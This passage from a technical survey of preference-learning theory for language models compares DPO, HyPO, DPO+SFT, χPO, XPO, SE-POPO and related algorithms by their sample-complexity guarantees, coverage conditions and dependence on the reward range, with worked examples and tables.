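Ideally, a learner would first discard every policy with KL(π ‖ π_ref) above 2R/β and then run DPO on the rest. Song and colleagues prove that this version has the same form of guarantee as RLHF. Nobody can check every setting of a language model's weights, so HyPO turns the limit into a penalty and minimises

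L(π) + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where L is the DPO loss. Each training step computes L on a batch of logged pairs. The current policy then writes new responses, and the algorithm estimates the gradient of the KL term from them by weighting the gradient of log π(y) by log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). A response that the policy writes far more often than π_ref does therefore becomes less likely. No labeller or reward model scores the new responses.

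The right λ depends on R, which the developer does not know, so in practice λ has to be tuned. Unlike PPO, HyPO does not train a reward model or a value network, but it is slower than DPO because it has to generate text. It did better than DPO in the paper's tests, which a later section covers.

### Coverage when responses share features

Density ratios don't account for similarities between responses, so they can understate how useful logged data are. Song and colleagues illustrate this in a simulation with 100 responses and a reward that is linear in 16 features. They drew 10,000 pairs from only the first 50 responses and placed the best response among the other 50. DPO and RLHF both made the best response more likely, because the logged pairs contained enough information about all 16 features.

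In the same runs, the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. Other researchers had already noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and treated this as a defect. In this simulation the drop is desirable, because the probability moves to better responses. A second simulation gave 500 responses unrelated rewards and drew pairs from half of them. DPO again moved probability to unseen responses, but this time the data contained no information about whether those responses were good.

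### The offline mirror of XPO

HyPO limits how far the policy can go, but it does not make the learner pessimistic about responses that the data barely cover. XPO suggests a simple way to do that. If an online learner becomes optimistic by lowering the probabilities of π_ref's responses, an offline learner should become pessimistic by raising them. The resulting method minimises

L(π) − α · Σ log π(y′ | x), with y′ drawn from π_ref.

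The added term is the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given text. Huang and colleagues therefore call the method DPO+SFT. Cen and colleagues obtain it by reversing the sign in VPO. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives it from an objective in which an adversary chooses the reward model.

Let F(r, π) be the improvement of π over π_ref if r were the true reward:

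F(r, π) = E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E_π and E_ref are averages over responses from π and π_ref. Write L(r) for the loss of r on the labels. The adversary looks for a reward that fits the labels well and makes the policy look bad, and the learner picks the policy that does best against it:

maximise over π the minimum over r of { α · F(r, π) + L(r) }.

This is the kind of pessimism that Zhan and colleagues analysed in 2023, and it involves the same impractical double search over policies and rewards. According to Huang and colleagues, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* proves a single-policy guarantee for it with general reward classes.

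If the learner may choose the worst reward first and then the best policy for it, the closed form of the tilt reduces the two searches to one, and the result is DPO+SFT. For a fixed r, the best policy is the tilt π_r, and F(r, π_r) equals G(π_r), the quantity behind XPO's exploration term. G(π_r) depends only on how likely π_r makes the responses of π_ref.

### Why the mirror breaks

An optimistic learner maximises α · F(r, π) − L(r) over both r and π. The order of the two maximisations does not affect the result, just as the largest entry in a table is the same whether one searches by rows or by columns. XPO can therefore use the closed form with any policy class.

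A maximum and a minimum cannot always be swapped. The maximum over π of the minimum over r is never above the minimum over r of the maximum over π, and it can be lower. The minimax theorem makes them equal if the expression is concave in π and convex in r and if both range over convex sets. F is concave in π and linear in r, and L is convex in r, so the remaining condition is that the set of rewards contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

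Linear rewards with fixed features meet this condition, since averaging two weight vectors gives another weight vector. Cen and colleagues prove their result for logged data in that setting, though their bound includes a term for how well the data cover the learned policy, so it is not purely a single-policy guarantee. Neural networks do not meet the condition, because the average of two networks' outputs is usually not the output of any network of the same size.

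Huang and colleagues trace the weakness of DPO+SFT to this exchange. XPO needs no such condition, which they find surprising, because it takes two maxima where DPO+SFT takes a maximum of minima. They also construct a problem on which the exchange fails. Its central part has one prompt, four responses and a class of two reward functions, r₁ and r₂. The last column of the table shows the average of r₁ and r₂, which is not in the class.

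| Response | Probability under π_ref | r₁ (true) | r₂ | Average of r₁ and r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| D | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No learner can reliably find B from n logged pairs, because B's concentrability is 2n. But a learner should at least be able to match the policy that always writes A, which has a concentrability of 2 and earns 1/2.

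For large n, the log contains neither B nor C with probability about 13%. All labels then concern A and D, on which r₁ and r₂ agree, so both rewards have the same loss. They also have the same SFT term, because they differ only by swapping B and C, which π_ref writes equally often. The two rewards therefore tie under DPO+SFT for every α, and the proof breaks the tie in favour of r₂. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the policy tilted by r₂ writes C 96% of the time and earns about 0.02.

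The original pessimistic method would avoid this, because always writing C earns 1 under r₂ but 0 under r₁, while always writing A earns 1/2 under both. After the exchange, the learner chooses one reward function and then treats it as correct.

A convex class would also contain the average reward. If that reward is added, DPO+SFT selects it for any positive α, because it fits the labels equally well and leaves less room for improvement over π_ref. The corresponding tilted policy produces A 99.8% of the time.

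Raising β to 0.15 reduces the loss on this prompt to about 0.03, because the stronger penalty keeps the policy away from C. To ensure that a larger β can't eliminate the loss overall, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally frequent prompt on which A has a reward of log(2)/(2 log n) and every other response has a reward of 0. When β exceeds 1/(2 log n), the tilt at most doubles A's odds on the second prompt, so the policy writes A no more than two-thirds of the time. The first prompt causes a loss of at least 1/16 when β is below that threshold, and the second causes a loss of at least log(2)/(16 log n) when β is above it. These losses occur with a probability of at least 6% for any α and β.

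Because of the logarithm, DPO+SFT needs more than 10^18 pairs to guarantee an error below 0.001 on all problems of this form. A method whose error shrinks like 1/√n needs on the order of a million.

Setting α = 0 turns DPO+SFT into plain DPO, which in this example gives the same policy as classical RLHF with rewards between 0 and 1. A bounded reward model therefore does not prevent the failure. Song and colleagues had conjectured that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot achieve a single-policy guarantee. The example supports this conjecture, at least for expected reward without the KL term. It also shows the harmful version of a pattern from their simulations. At β = 0.05, DPO makes A and D, the only responses in the data, less likely than under π_ref and shifts that probability to a response with zero reward.

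### χPO: a penalty that matches the error

The repair that Huang and colleagues propose replaces the KL penalty with one that measures how far reward errors can spread. Let s be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps on pairs from π_ref, and let e(y, y′) be the error on one pair. If y comes from a policy π and y′ from π_ref, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E|e(y, y′)| = E_ref[ (π(y)/π_ref(y)) · |e(y, y′)| ] ≤ s · √( E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y))²] ) = s · √(C^π).

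C^π is the average of π/π_ref over responses from π, the milder form of single-policy concentrability. It equals 1 + 2D, where D, the χ² divergence, is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under π_ref. So the χ² divergence directly limits the error in π that can come from the data.

A small KL divergence does not rule out large growth in reward errors, because it averages only the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probabilities and those of π_ref. For example, a policy might follow π_ref except that 1% of the time it writes a response to which π_ref gives a probability of one in ten billion. Its KL divergence is only about 0.17, but its C^π is about one million, so reward errors can grow a thousandfold.

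A χ² penalty alone would spoil the step that makes DPO simple. Its optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and one cannot then recover their rewards from the policy. Huang and colleagues therefore keep a KL penalty next to the χ² penalty. With z for the density ratio π/π_ref, the combined penalty is the average under π_ref of

f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z,

and its derivative is φ(z) = z + log z. At the optimum, the reward equals β · φ(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. As in DPO, the constant cancels when one compares two responses. Their algorithm, χPO, is therefore DPO with log(π/π_ref) replaced by π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), plus a step that clips each implied reward gap to between −2R_max and 2R_max.

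The extra term makes the policy react less strongly to an estimated reward. If a response is as likely under the policy as under π_ref, raising its implicit reward by 1 at β = 0.1 requires making it 22,000 times as likely in DPO but only about 9 times as likely in χPO, because z grows much faster than log z. In general, the optimal policy's density ratio is at most of order 1 + R_max/β, compared with e^(R_max/β) under a KL penalty alone.

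On the four-response example with n = 1,000, χPO can use β = 1/√n, which is about 0.03. If the fitted reward is again r₂, χPO produces A about 99% of the time and C less than 1%. DPO with the same β and the same wrong reward produces C 99.99% of the time.

### The guarantee for χPO

The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels on n pairs from π_ref and true rewards between 0 and R_max. The class Π must contain the policy that is optimal under the combined penalty, which is not the π⋆ of the KL-regularised objective. For every policy in Π, the gap between the implicit rewards of any two responses must be at most V_max. Let J(π) be expected reward alone. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies, for all policies π at once and up to constants,

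J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C^π) · s + β · C^π + s²/β, where s = V_max · e^(2R_max) · √( log(|Π|/δ)/n ).

The proof uses the fact that π̂ is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward under the combined penalty. Its loss relative to π therefore has two parts:

[ √(C^π) · s + β · C^π ] + [ √(C^π̂) · s − β · C^π̂ ].

The first bracket accounts for how far reward errors and the penalty can make the learner underrate π. The second accounts for how far the learner can overrate its own policy, π̂. In the second bracket, the error grows only with the square root of C^π̂ while the penalty grows in proportion to C^π̂, so the bracket is at most s²/(4β) however badly the data cover π̂. The penalty therefore provides pessimism without a confidence set. A KL penalty cannot guarantee this bound, because C^π̂ can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

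The bound on implicit rewards limits every density ratio in Π to about V_max/β, but this all-policy coverage is too weak to explain the theorem's rate, because β has to shrink as data accumulate. With β of order 1/√n, ratios can be as large as √n, and an all-policy guarantee would give an error of order n^(−1/4). That would require about 1/ε⁴ labels, whereas the theorem requires about 1/ε². Huang and colleagues add that a policy class for DPO must allow ratios of about e^(R_max/β) to contain π⋆, so the same limit cannot be imposed for DPO.

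The χ² penalty also works in classical RLHF, where a developer fits an explicit reward model and then maximises it. With a smoothed χ² penalty, the guarantee again depends on single-policy concentrability, and R_max replaces V_max. For this kind of guarantee, the choice of penalty matters more than whether the policy generates text during training.

### Tuning β

In χPO, β controls the strength of pessimism. If it is too large, the term β · C^π dominates and the learner stays close to π_ref. If it is too small, s²/β dominates and the learner trusts rewards that the data barely support. The two terms are equal at β = s/√(C^π), and the error is then of order s · √(C^π). This gives

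n ≈ V_max² · e^(4R_max) · C^π · log(|Π|/δ) / ε².

That choice of β requires knowing the concentrability of the policy the developer hopes to match. A developer who doesn't know it can set β = s, but the error becomes s · C^π and the number of labels needed grows with the square of C^π. If C^π is 100, this requires 100 times as many labels. Huang and colleagues prove that, when Π comes from a class of bounded rewards, a single β achieves the better rate against all policies at once. They say it is unclear how to find this β from data, because it depends on the unknown rewards. Π must also contain the optimal policy for whichever β the developer chooses.

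Still, χPO seems to tolerate a poor choice of β better than DPO. In a small summarisation test with β = 0.005 and four passes over the data, χPO beat the baseline text 51.6% of the time, while DPO beat it 0.5% of the time. The version of χPO tested used a modified link function with two extra settings, so the theorem does not cover it exactly.

### XPO and χPO side by side

XPO and χPO each change one term in the DPO loss, and their guarantees have almost the same form.

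| | XPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One new label per round, comparing a response from the current policy with one from π_ref | n labelled pairs from π_ref, collected before training |
| Policy that Π must contain | Optimum under the KL penalty | Optimum under the combined χ² and KL penalty |
| Other assumptions | Bradley–Terry labels; log(π/π_ref) within V_max/β of zero; nothing random after the prompt except the policy's choices | Bradley–Terry labels; implicit reward gaps of at most V_max |
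| Coverage quantity | Coverability of Π, C_cov | Single-policy concentrability of the comparator, C^π |
| Labels for an error of ε, up to constants and logarithms | (V_max + R_max)² · e^(4R_max) · C_cov · log(size of Π) / ε² | V_max² · e^(4R_max) · C^π · log(size of Π) / ε², with the best β |
| Dependence on R_max | Exponential, e^(4R_max) | Exponential, e^(4R_max) |
| Comparator | π⋆, judged by reward minus the KL penalty | Any policy, judged by reward alone |
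| Setting that depends on unknown coverage | α | β |

If both policy classes come from rewards between 0 and R_max, V_max is at most R_max for XPO and 2R_max for χPO. The comparison then comes down to C_cov against C^π, and the two small problems from the first section show that either can be far larger. (Strictly, their policies must give every response a small positive probability to satisfy the assumptions on V_max, but this hardly changes the figures when β is small.)

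In the two-response problem, C_cov is 2 and C^π is one million for the policy that always writes the better response, so XPO's bound is about 500,000 times smaller than χPO's. In the problem with K = 1,000 responses, C^π is 2 and C_cov is 1,000, so χPO's bound is about 500 times smaller.

The strict improvement that Xie and colleagues report for XPO therefore does not extend to χPO. They say in a footnote that single-policy versions of coverage can be problematic for similar reasons. This is true in the two-response problem, where π_ref almost never generates the response the learner needs, but not in the K-response problem.

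The methods also behave differently when labels are scarce. χPO's guarantee holds for every comparator, including π_ref, whose concentrability is 1. So with a suitable β and enough pairs to make s small, χPO cannot end up much worse than the model it started from, even if it cannot find the best response. XPO has no such guarantee in its early rounds, when it is still trying unfamiliar responses.

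An online learner can combine the two approaches by using half its labels on pairs from π_ref to run χPO, using the other half to run XPO, and keeping whichever policy does better on validation data. Not counting validation data, this needs at most about twice as many labels as the smaller of the two bounds. A learner with only logged pairs cannot do this, and a 2026 lower bound, described in a later section, limits what any method can achieve with them.

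## The exponential cost of a wide reward range, 2025

The guarantees for XPO and χPO both contain the factor e^(4R_max). Like κ in the earlier bounds, it reflects how little labels reveal about the size of a reward gap when one response nearly always wins.

### Why near-certain wins are uninformative

A win rate of 99% corresponds to a reward gap of log 99, or about 4.6. At 99.5% the gap is 5.3, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. An error of less than one percentage point in a win rate can therefore hide an error of 2.3 in reward. For small errors,

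error in the reward gap ≈ error in the win probability / σ′(gap),

where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the logistic curve. The slope is 1/4 at a gap of zero and about 0.01 at a gap of 4.6, and beyond that it shrinks like e^(−z). Dividing by the smallest slope that could occur, as the usual proofs do, costs a factor of at least order e^(R_max).

XPO's error bound contains the factor e^(2R_max). If the best response beats the worst 99% of the time, R_max is 4.6 and this factor is 99², or about 9,800. The number of labels needed to guarantee a given error grows with the square of this factor, so it is multiplied by 99⁴, or about 10⁸. Questions with a single correct answer can have even more lopsided win rates.

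The flat part of the curve slows learning most when the learner compares strong responses with weak ones. Suppose two strong responses differ in reward by 1, and a weak response scores 4.6 below the lower of them. The strong responses beat the weak one 99.0% and 99.6% of the time, and the learner needs about 2,700 comparisons with the weak response before the gap between these two win rates is twice its standard error. If the learner compares the two strong responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons give the same confidence.

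In February 2025, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* showed that an online learner can avoid this exponential dependence by choosing better comparisons. Xie and colleagues had called the dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

### A bonus on win probability

The paper's algorithm, SE-POPO, repeatedly runs a simpler one called POPO. During one run of POPO, the current policy writes the first response of each pair and a fixed comparison policy π_c writes the second. After each label, POPO selects the policy in Π that minimises

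L_t(π) − α · E[ σ( β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) ) ],

with y from π and y′ from π_c. The expectation is the win rate that π would achieve against π_c if its implicit reward were correct. POPO is therefore optimistic about win probability, while XPO is optimistic about reward. The difference is largest for responses that already look very good. Raising a response's estimated lead from 5 to 10 adds 5 to a bonus on reward but less than 0.7 percentage points to a bonus on win probability.

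Computing this bonus requires new text from π during optimisation, but no new labels. A version that takes less computation keeps only σ(−β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))), averaged over responses from π_c. The two versions nearly agree for small β. The second version lowers the same kind of log-probability as XPO's exploration term, but passes it through σ first.

Let y⋆ be the response with the highest reward, and let η be the average shortfall in win rate against π_c:

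η = E[ P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ],

where y comes from the policy that POPO returns, a random choice among its T policies. With high probability, η is at most of order

√( d · log|Π| / T ) + β · C_KL,

up to logarithms. Here d is the number of features that describe the win probabilities, and C_KL is the KL divergence from the reward-maximising policy to π_ref. The bound has no factor of e^(R_max), because the labels measure win probabilities directly and the proof never divides by a slope. For a developer who only wants to beat a strong fixed opponent as often as possible, one run of POPO is enough.

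### From win rates to rewards

A high win rate does not guarantee a high reward. If y leads y′ by 7 and y⋆ leads it by 10, then y falls short by 3 in reward but by less than 0.1 percentage points in win rate. The central lemma excludes such cases. If y leads y′ by at most 1, and R_max is at least 1, then

r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [ P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ].

The proof considers three cases. Under the lemma's condition, y beats y′ at most 75% of the time.

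- If y⋆ beats y′ more than 80% of the time, the win rates differ by at least 1/20. The reward shortfall is at most R_max, so the inequality holds.
- If y beats y′ less than 45% of the time, the win rates again differ by at least 1/20, because y⋆ beats y′ at least half the time.
- Otherwise, both leads over y′ lie between −1/2 and 3/2. The slope of σ is above 1/20 throughout that range, so the win rates differ by at least a twentieth of the reward shortfall.

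When π_ref is poor, the rewards of a good policy's responses exceed those of π_ref's responses by far more than 1, so the lemma doesn't apply. SE-POPO therefore uses π_ref as the comparison policy only for the first run of POPO. Each later run uses the policy returned by the previous run. About R_max runs are enough, because each one raises the reward by a constant amount on most responses.

Few new responses lead the comparison response by at most 1 and still trail y⋆ by more than 1. Such a response has a win rate at least 0.15 below that of y⋆. The gap is smallest when the response leads by 1 and y⋆ leads by 2, which gives win rates of 73% and 88%. Since η is the average win-rate gap between y⋆ and the new responses, and no gap is negative, at most a share η/0.15 of new responses are of this kind, or less than 0.7% when η = 0.001. All the others either lead the comparison response by more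 than 1 or are already within 1 of y⋆. No response trails y⋆ by more than R_max, so after about R_max stages nearly all responses from the comparison policy are within 1 of y⋆.

Li and Yan's example against a fixed comparison policy, with rewards of 0, 8 and 10, shows the benefit of updating the policy between stages. SE-POPO's first stage only has to learn that the two good responses beat the worst one. In the second stage, the comparison policy already produces good responses, and the best response wins 88% of its comparisons with the second best.

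Once the comparison policy is good, the lemma covers nearly all pairs in one final run. Adding up the failures from all stages gives a final reward error of order R_max³ · η. An error of ε then takes R_max⁶ · d · log|Π|/ε² labels per stage, and the R_max stages together take

d · R_max⁷ · log|Π| / ε²,

up to constants and logarithms. The seventh power is probably higher than necessary. The published proof allows a share of order R_max · η of the responses to fail in each stage. The count of stuck responses above gives a share of order η, which would reduce the seventh power to the fifth.

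### The conditions, and a comparison with XPO

Besides Bradley–Terry labels and a finite class of rewards that contains the true one, the theorem makes three assumptions that XPO does not need:

- Every reward in the class gives win probabilities that are linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses.
- C_KL is bounded.
- β shrinks faster than 1/√T.

XPO instead assumes that log(π/π_ref) is bounded for every policy in Π and that coverability is finite.

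SE-POPO needs the condition on β because its theorem measures a policy by reward alone, which makes the KL penalty a source of error, of order β · R_max³ · C_KL. Suppose R_max is 4.6 and π_ref produces the best response once in a million attempts, so C_KL is about 14. Leaving out constants, the error is about 130 at β = 0.1, far above the largest possible loss, and β would have to be about 0.00007 to bring it down to 0.1. XPO's guarantee is for the KL-regularised objective and holds for any positive β.

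The linearity assumption fits poorly with a linear reward, because σ turns linear rewards into nonlinear win probabilities. An appendix therefore replaces d with a coefficient like the one in XPO's general theorem, but defined by errors in win probability instead of reward. The coverability argument from XPO's proof also works for these errors, because the second response again comes from a fixed policy, and it bounds the coefficient by about C_cov · log T.

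The two theorems as stated are not directly comparable, because d and C_cov measure different things and the theorems use different objectives. The comparison is fair when both bounds use C_cov and β is close to zero. SE-POPO's bound is then far smaller if R_max is large.

That advantage is less certain for linear rewards over a very large set of responses, where C_cov can be enormous. The learner then has to rely on the linear structure, and the standard bounds for measures of this type, such as the eluder dimension, contain the squared ratio between the steepest and flattest slopes of σ. The exponential factor may therefore return through the coefficient. The paper's claim that its guarantee dominates those of all existing exploration algorithms holds only for unregularised reward and only when the coefficient stays moderate.

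### Moving the factor into a lower-order term

Work on logistic bandits had already reduced the cost of a flat curve in a related problem. In a logistic bandit, the learner takes one action per round and observes success or failure, with success probability σ(θ·φ). *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) proved a regret bound of order

d√T + κ · d² · (log T)²,

where κ is one divided by the smallest slope, as before. Earlier bounds had multiplied √T by κ. The improvement relies on the slope at each observation instead of the worst slope anywhere. Regret in this problem counts lost successes, so where the curve is flat, even large errors in θ cost few of them.

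In preference learning, a flat region can hide a large loss of reward, so the same argument needs an extra step. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) exploited the shape of σ for linear rewards, in a setting where an adversary may corrupt some labels. The extension to general reward classes came with Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, first fits a reward r₁ by maximum likelihood and picks the response y with the highest r₁. It then searches its confidence set for a reward r₂ and a second response y′ that maximise

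r₁(y′) + 2 · { [r₁(y) − r₁(y′)] − [r₂(y) − r₂(y′)] }.

The first term favours a second response that looks good. The second favours one whose gap to y is uncertain.

With these weights, the combined shortfall of the two responses satisfies

2r(y⋆) − r(y) − r(y′) ≤ e₁ + 2e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors of r₁ and r₂ on the gap between y and y′. If both errors are at most u, the combined shortfall is at most 3u, so both responses are nearly optimal. Their true gap is then at most 3u and the estimated gaps at most 4u, which keeps the slope above σ′(4u). In rounds with larger errors the slope may be tiny. But each of those labels still gives some information, so for linear rewards the number of such rounds grows only logarithmically with T.

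The argument fails if only the first response is good, because a poor second response can still put the comparison on the flat part of the curve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a learner should control the quality of both responses, even if users will see only the first.

For rewards linear in d features, their regret bound is of order

d√(R_max · T) + d² · R_max² · e^(2R_max),

up to constants and logarithms. The first term matches a known lower bound in its dependence on d and T. The exponential term is of lower order because it grows only logarithmically with T, but it can still dominate in practice. In terms of labels, the two terms become d² · R_max/ε² and d² · R_max² · e^(2R_max)/ε. At R_max = 4.6, the first is larger only when ε is below about 1/45,000.

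The table shows how each bound depends on R_max and ε. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the factors for dimension, coverage and class size, so it can't be used to rank the methods. For XPO, it assumes V_max = R_max.

| Method | Part of the label count due to R_max and ε | R_max = 4.6, ε = 0.1 | R_max = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 4R_max² · e^(4R_max) / ε² | 8 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10²¹ |
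| SE-POPO | R_max⁷ / ε² | 4 × 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| SI-CDB | R_max/ε² + R_max² · e^(2R_max)/ε | 2 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10¹¹ |

Zhang and colleagues object that SE-POPO avoids the exponential factor by measuring regret in win probability against a fixed policy, which doesn't establish a bound on reward regret. They are right about a single run of POPO. SE-POPO's main theorem does bound the reward shortfall, but only for the final policy. Its early stages deliberately use poor comparison responses, and the theorem doesn't limit how much reward this loses. SI-CDB counts the reward lost on both responses in every round, but it needs an exact search over all responses and all plausible rewards, which is impossible for a language model.

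Li and Yan prove a regret bound that is polynomial in every parameter, but only for a single prompt with a limited number of responses, A. Their learner compares each policy with the previous one. Without a KL penalty, its regret is of order

( A^(3/2) · R_max^(3/2) + A² · R_max ) · √T.

With a KL penalty, the regret grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), so the number of labels grows like 1/ε^(2+β), which is 1/ε^2.1 at β = 0.1 and 1/ε³ at β = 1. The bound also assumes that π_ref does not strongly favour responses that people clearly reject. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without an exponential factor must have a slower rate of this kind when β is positive. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) is consistent with this conjecture, since its regret bound grows only logarithmically in T but contains a factor of e^(1/β). Neither result proves that avoiding the exponential factor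 requires a slower rate.

### Logged preferences and the reward range

A learner with logged pairs cannot replace weak comparison responses with stronger ones. Suppose π_ref produces a response with reward 10 once in 10,000 samples, a response with reward 8 equally often, and otherwise a response with reward 0. The policy that always produces the best response then has a single-policy concentrability of 10,000.

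Only two kinds of logged pairs help to show which of the two good responses is better: direct comparisons between them, which occur once in 50 million pairs, and pairs in which the poor response beats a good one. A log of a million pairs has about a 91% chance of containing neither kind. The learner must then guess, and a wrong guess incurs a loss of 2. An online learner that has found both good responses can identify the better one with a handful of direct comparisons.

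More generally, if π_ref writes each good response with probability q, the log must contain on the order of

(1/q) · min( 1/q, e^(R_max) )

pairs. The concentrability is 1/q. No guarantee for logged data can therefore be both proportional to single-policy concentrability and polynomial in R_max. For bounds of the form that χPO achieves, some exponential factor is unavoidable. The example does not rule out a bound that is polynomial in R_max and grows with the square of concentrability. The general lower bound for logged preferences by Kim and colleagues concerns coverage and dimension, so it does not settle this either.

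Richer labels offer another way to avoid the exponential factor. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) record both what a person chooses and how long the choice takes. They use a drift–diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. When the reward gap between two options is large, the average decision time is roughly inversely proportional to the gap. The better option wins more than 99% of the time at gaps of both 5 and 10, but the decision takes about twice as long at 5. For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues find that the error of ordinary preference learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while using response times reduces this to polynomial growth. They tested the method on preferences between images. The method requires an accurate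 timing model and human labellers, since the time a language model takes to produce a label need not reflect the strength of a preference.

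## When ordinary on-policy sampling is enough, 2024 to 2026

Most of the guarantees so far need a number of labels that grows like 1/ε², the usual rate for learning without a KL penalty. Most of the proofs reach this rate by ignoring what the penalty contributes. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, showed that for a fixed β the number grows only like 1/ε once ε is small enough. Later papers reached the same rate without an exploration bonus. In January 2026 Kim and colleagues instead tracked how coverage changes while on-policy DPO collects labels.

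### Why small reward errors cost so little

Suppose the learner's estimate of the reward is r + Δ, so Δ(y) is its error on response y, and suppose it plays the tilted policy π̂ for that estimate. Its shortfall is β · KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆). To see how large this is, let π_s be the tilted policy for the reward r + sΔ. As s goes from 0 to 1, π_s moves from π⋆ to π̂. Let A(s) be the logarithm of the sum that normalises π_s. Its first derivative is the average of Δ/β under π_s, its second derivative is the variance of Δ/β, and the KL divergence equals A(0) − A(1) + A′(1). By Taylor's theorem, the shortfall on each prompt is

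J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ s · Var_{π_s}(Δ) ds,

which is at most 1/(2β) times the largest variance of Δ along the path. Zhao and colleagues prove a slightly looser version, with the average of Δ² in place of the variance. The variance form also shows that an error shared by all responses costs nothing.

If β is 0.1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 0.0125. If the errors are a tenth as large, this bound is a hundredth as large. This quadratic scaling fails without a penalty, because the best policy then always writes the highest-reward response. A small error can reverse the ranking of two responses with similar rewards, and the shortfall can be as large as the error.

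Xiong and colleagues had already written the shortfall as the reward error times the difference in average features between π⋆ and π̂, minus a KL term. When β is fixed, the feature difference shrinks along with the reward error, because nearly equal rewards give nearly equal tilted policies. The shortfall is thus a product of two small quantities. Xiong and colleagues dropped the KL term and did not use the fact that the feature difference is also small, so they got the slower rate.

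If there are M candidate rewards and the data cover the relevant responses, the squared error after n labels is of order log(M)/n, times a factor that depends on how flat σ is. The shortfall is then of order log(M)/(βn), so about log(M)/(βε) labels are enough to reduce it to ε.

### How small ε has to be

The faster rate has a limit, which Zhao and colleagues establish with a lower bound. For β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, every learner needs on the order of

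min( log(M)/(βε), log(M)/ε² )

labels on some problem, whether it observes rewards or preferences. The first expression is smaller only when ε is below β. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001 the penalty reduces 1,000,000 to 10,000, leaving out log(M). At β = 0.001 it saves nothing.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* gives the same threshold as a number of rounds, T. With K responses and directly observed rewards, regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, until T reaches about K/β². The logarithmic bound applies only after that. For 1,000 responses, the threshold is about 100,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 10 million at β = 0.01.

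The same pattern holds for logged data. For S prompts with A responses each, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the error. The error is of order √(S·A·C/n) until n reaches about S·A·C/β², and S·A·C/(βn) after that, where C is the single-policy concentrability of π⋆. So the quadratic effect of errors is a property of the objective that also benefits a learner with a fixed log, which means the difference between online and logged labels has to come from C.

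### Getting by with less exploration

The formula for the shortfall averages errors over π_s, a policy defined by a mixture of the estimated and the true reward, and the learner has never sampled from that policy. Each of the following algorithms handles this problem differently, which affects how its guarantee depends on β.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, still use optimism. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, observes rewards directly and adds a confidence width to the estimate for each response. With high probability the estimate then exceeds the true reward everywhere, and in that case the relevant average of squared errors is largest at s = 1, under the policy the learner actually plays. The regret is therefore at most 4/β times the sum of the squared widths. For linear rewards, the determinant argument limits that sum directly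 to order d log T, apart from the squared radius of the confidence set. Earlier proofs had to add up the widths themselves, which is where √T came from. For general classes the regret is of order

(1/β) · E · log(MT/δ),

where E is the eluder dimension. This was the first logarithmic bound for the contextual problem without a coverage assumption, but it is not evidence that a learner can do without a bonus.

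The two-stage method in the 2024 paper needs no bonus. The learner first collects m labelled pairs from π_ref, fits a reward and computes its tilted policy. It then collects n pairs from that policy and refits the reward to all the data. With preference labels and rewards between 0 and R_max, the theorem asks for

m ≈ e^(R_max) · D² · log(M)/β² and n ≈ e^(R_max) · log(M)/(βε).

D² measures how well π_ref covers the reward class. It is based on the difference between two rewards in the class, after removing any shift that affects all responses equally. D² is the largest possible ratio, over all such pairs and all responses, of the squared difference on one response to the variance of the difference under π_ref. With d features and a well-chosen π_ref, D² can be of order d.

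The first stage reduces the reward error to at most β on every response. Since a change of β in reward changes a response's weight by a factor of e, the policy for the second stage is within a factor of e⁴, or about 55, of every policy on the path. The second stage therefore no longer depends on how good π_ref was, and coverage adds to the total number of labels instead of multiplying it. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each stage needs about 10,000 labels, leaving out common factors. Multiplying the second stage's count by D² would raise it to a million.

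D² can still be very large. In the two-response problem, where π_ref generates the good response with probability p, D² is about 1/(4p). At β = 0.01, this is about 67,000, and dividing by β² gives about 670 million labels for the first stage. Seeing the good response once takes only about 268,000 samples.

### Greedy sampling

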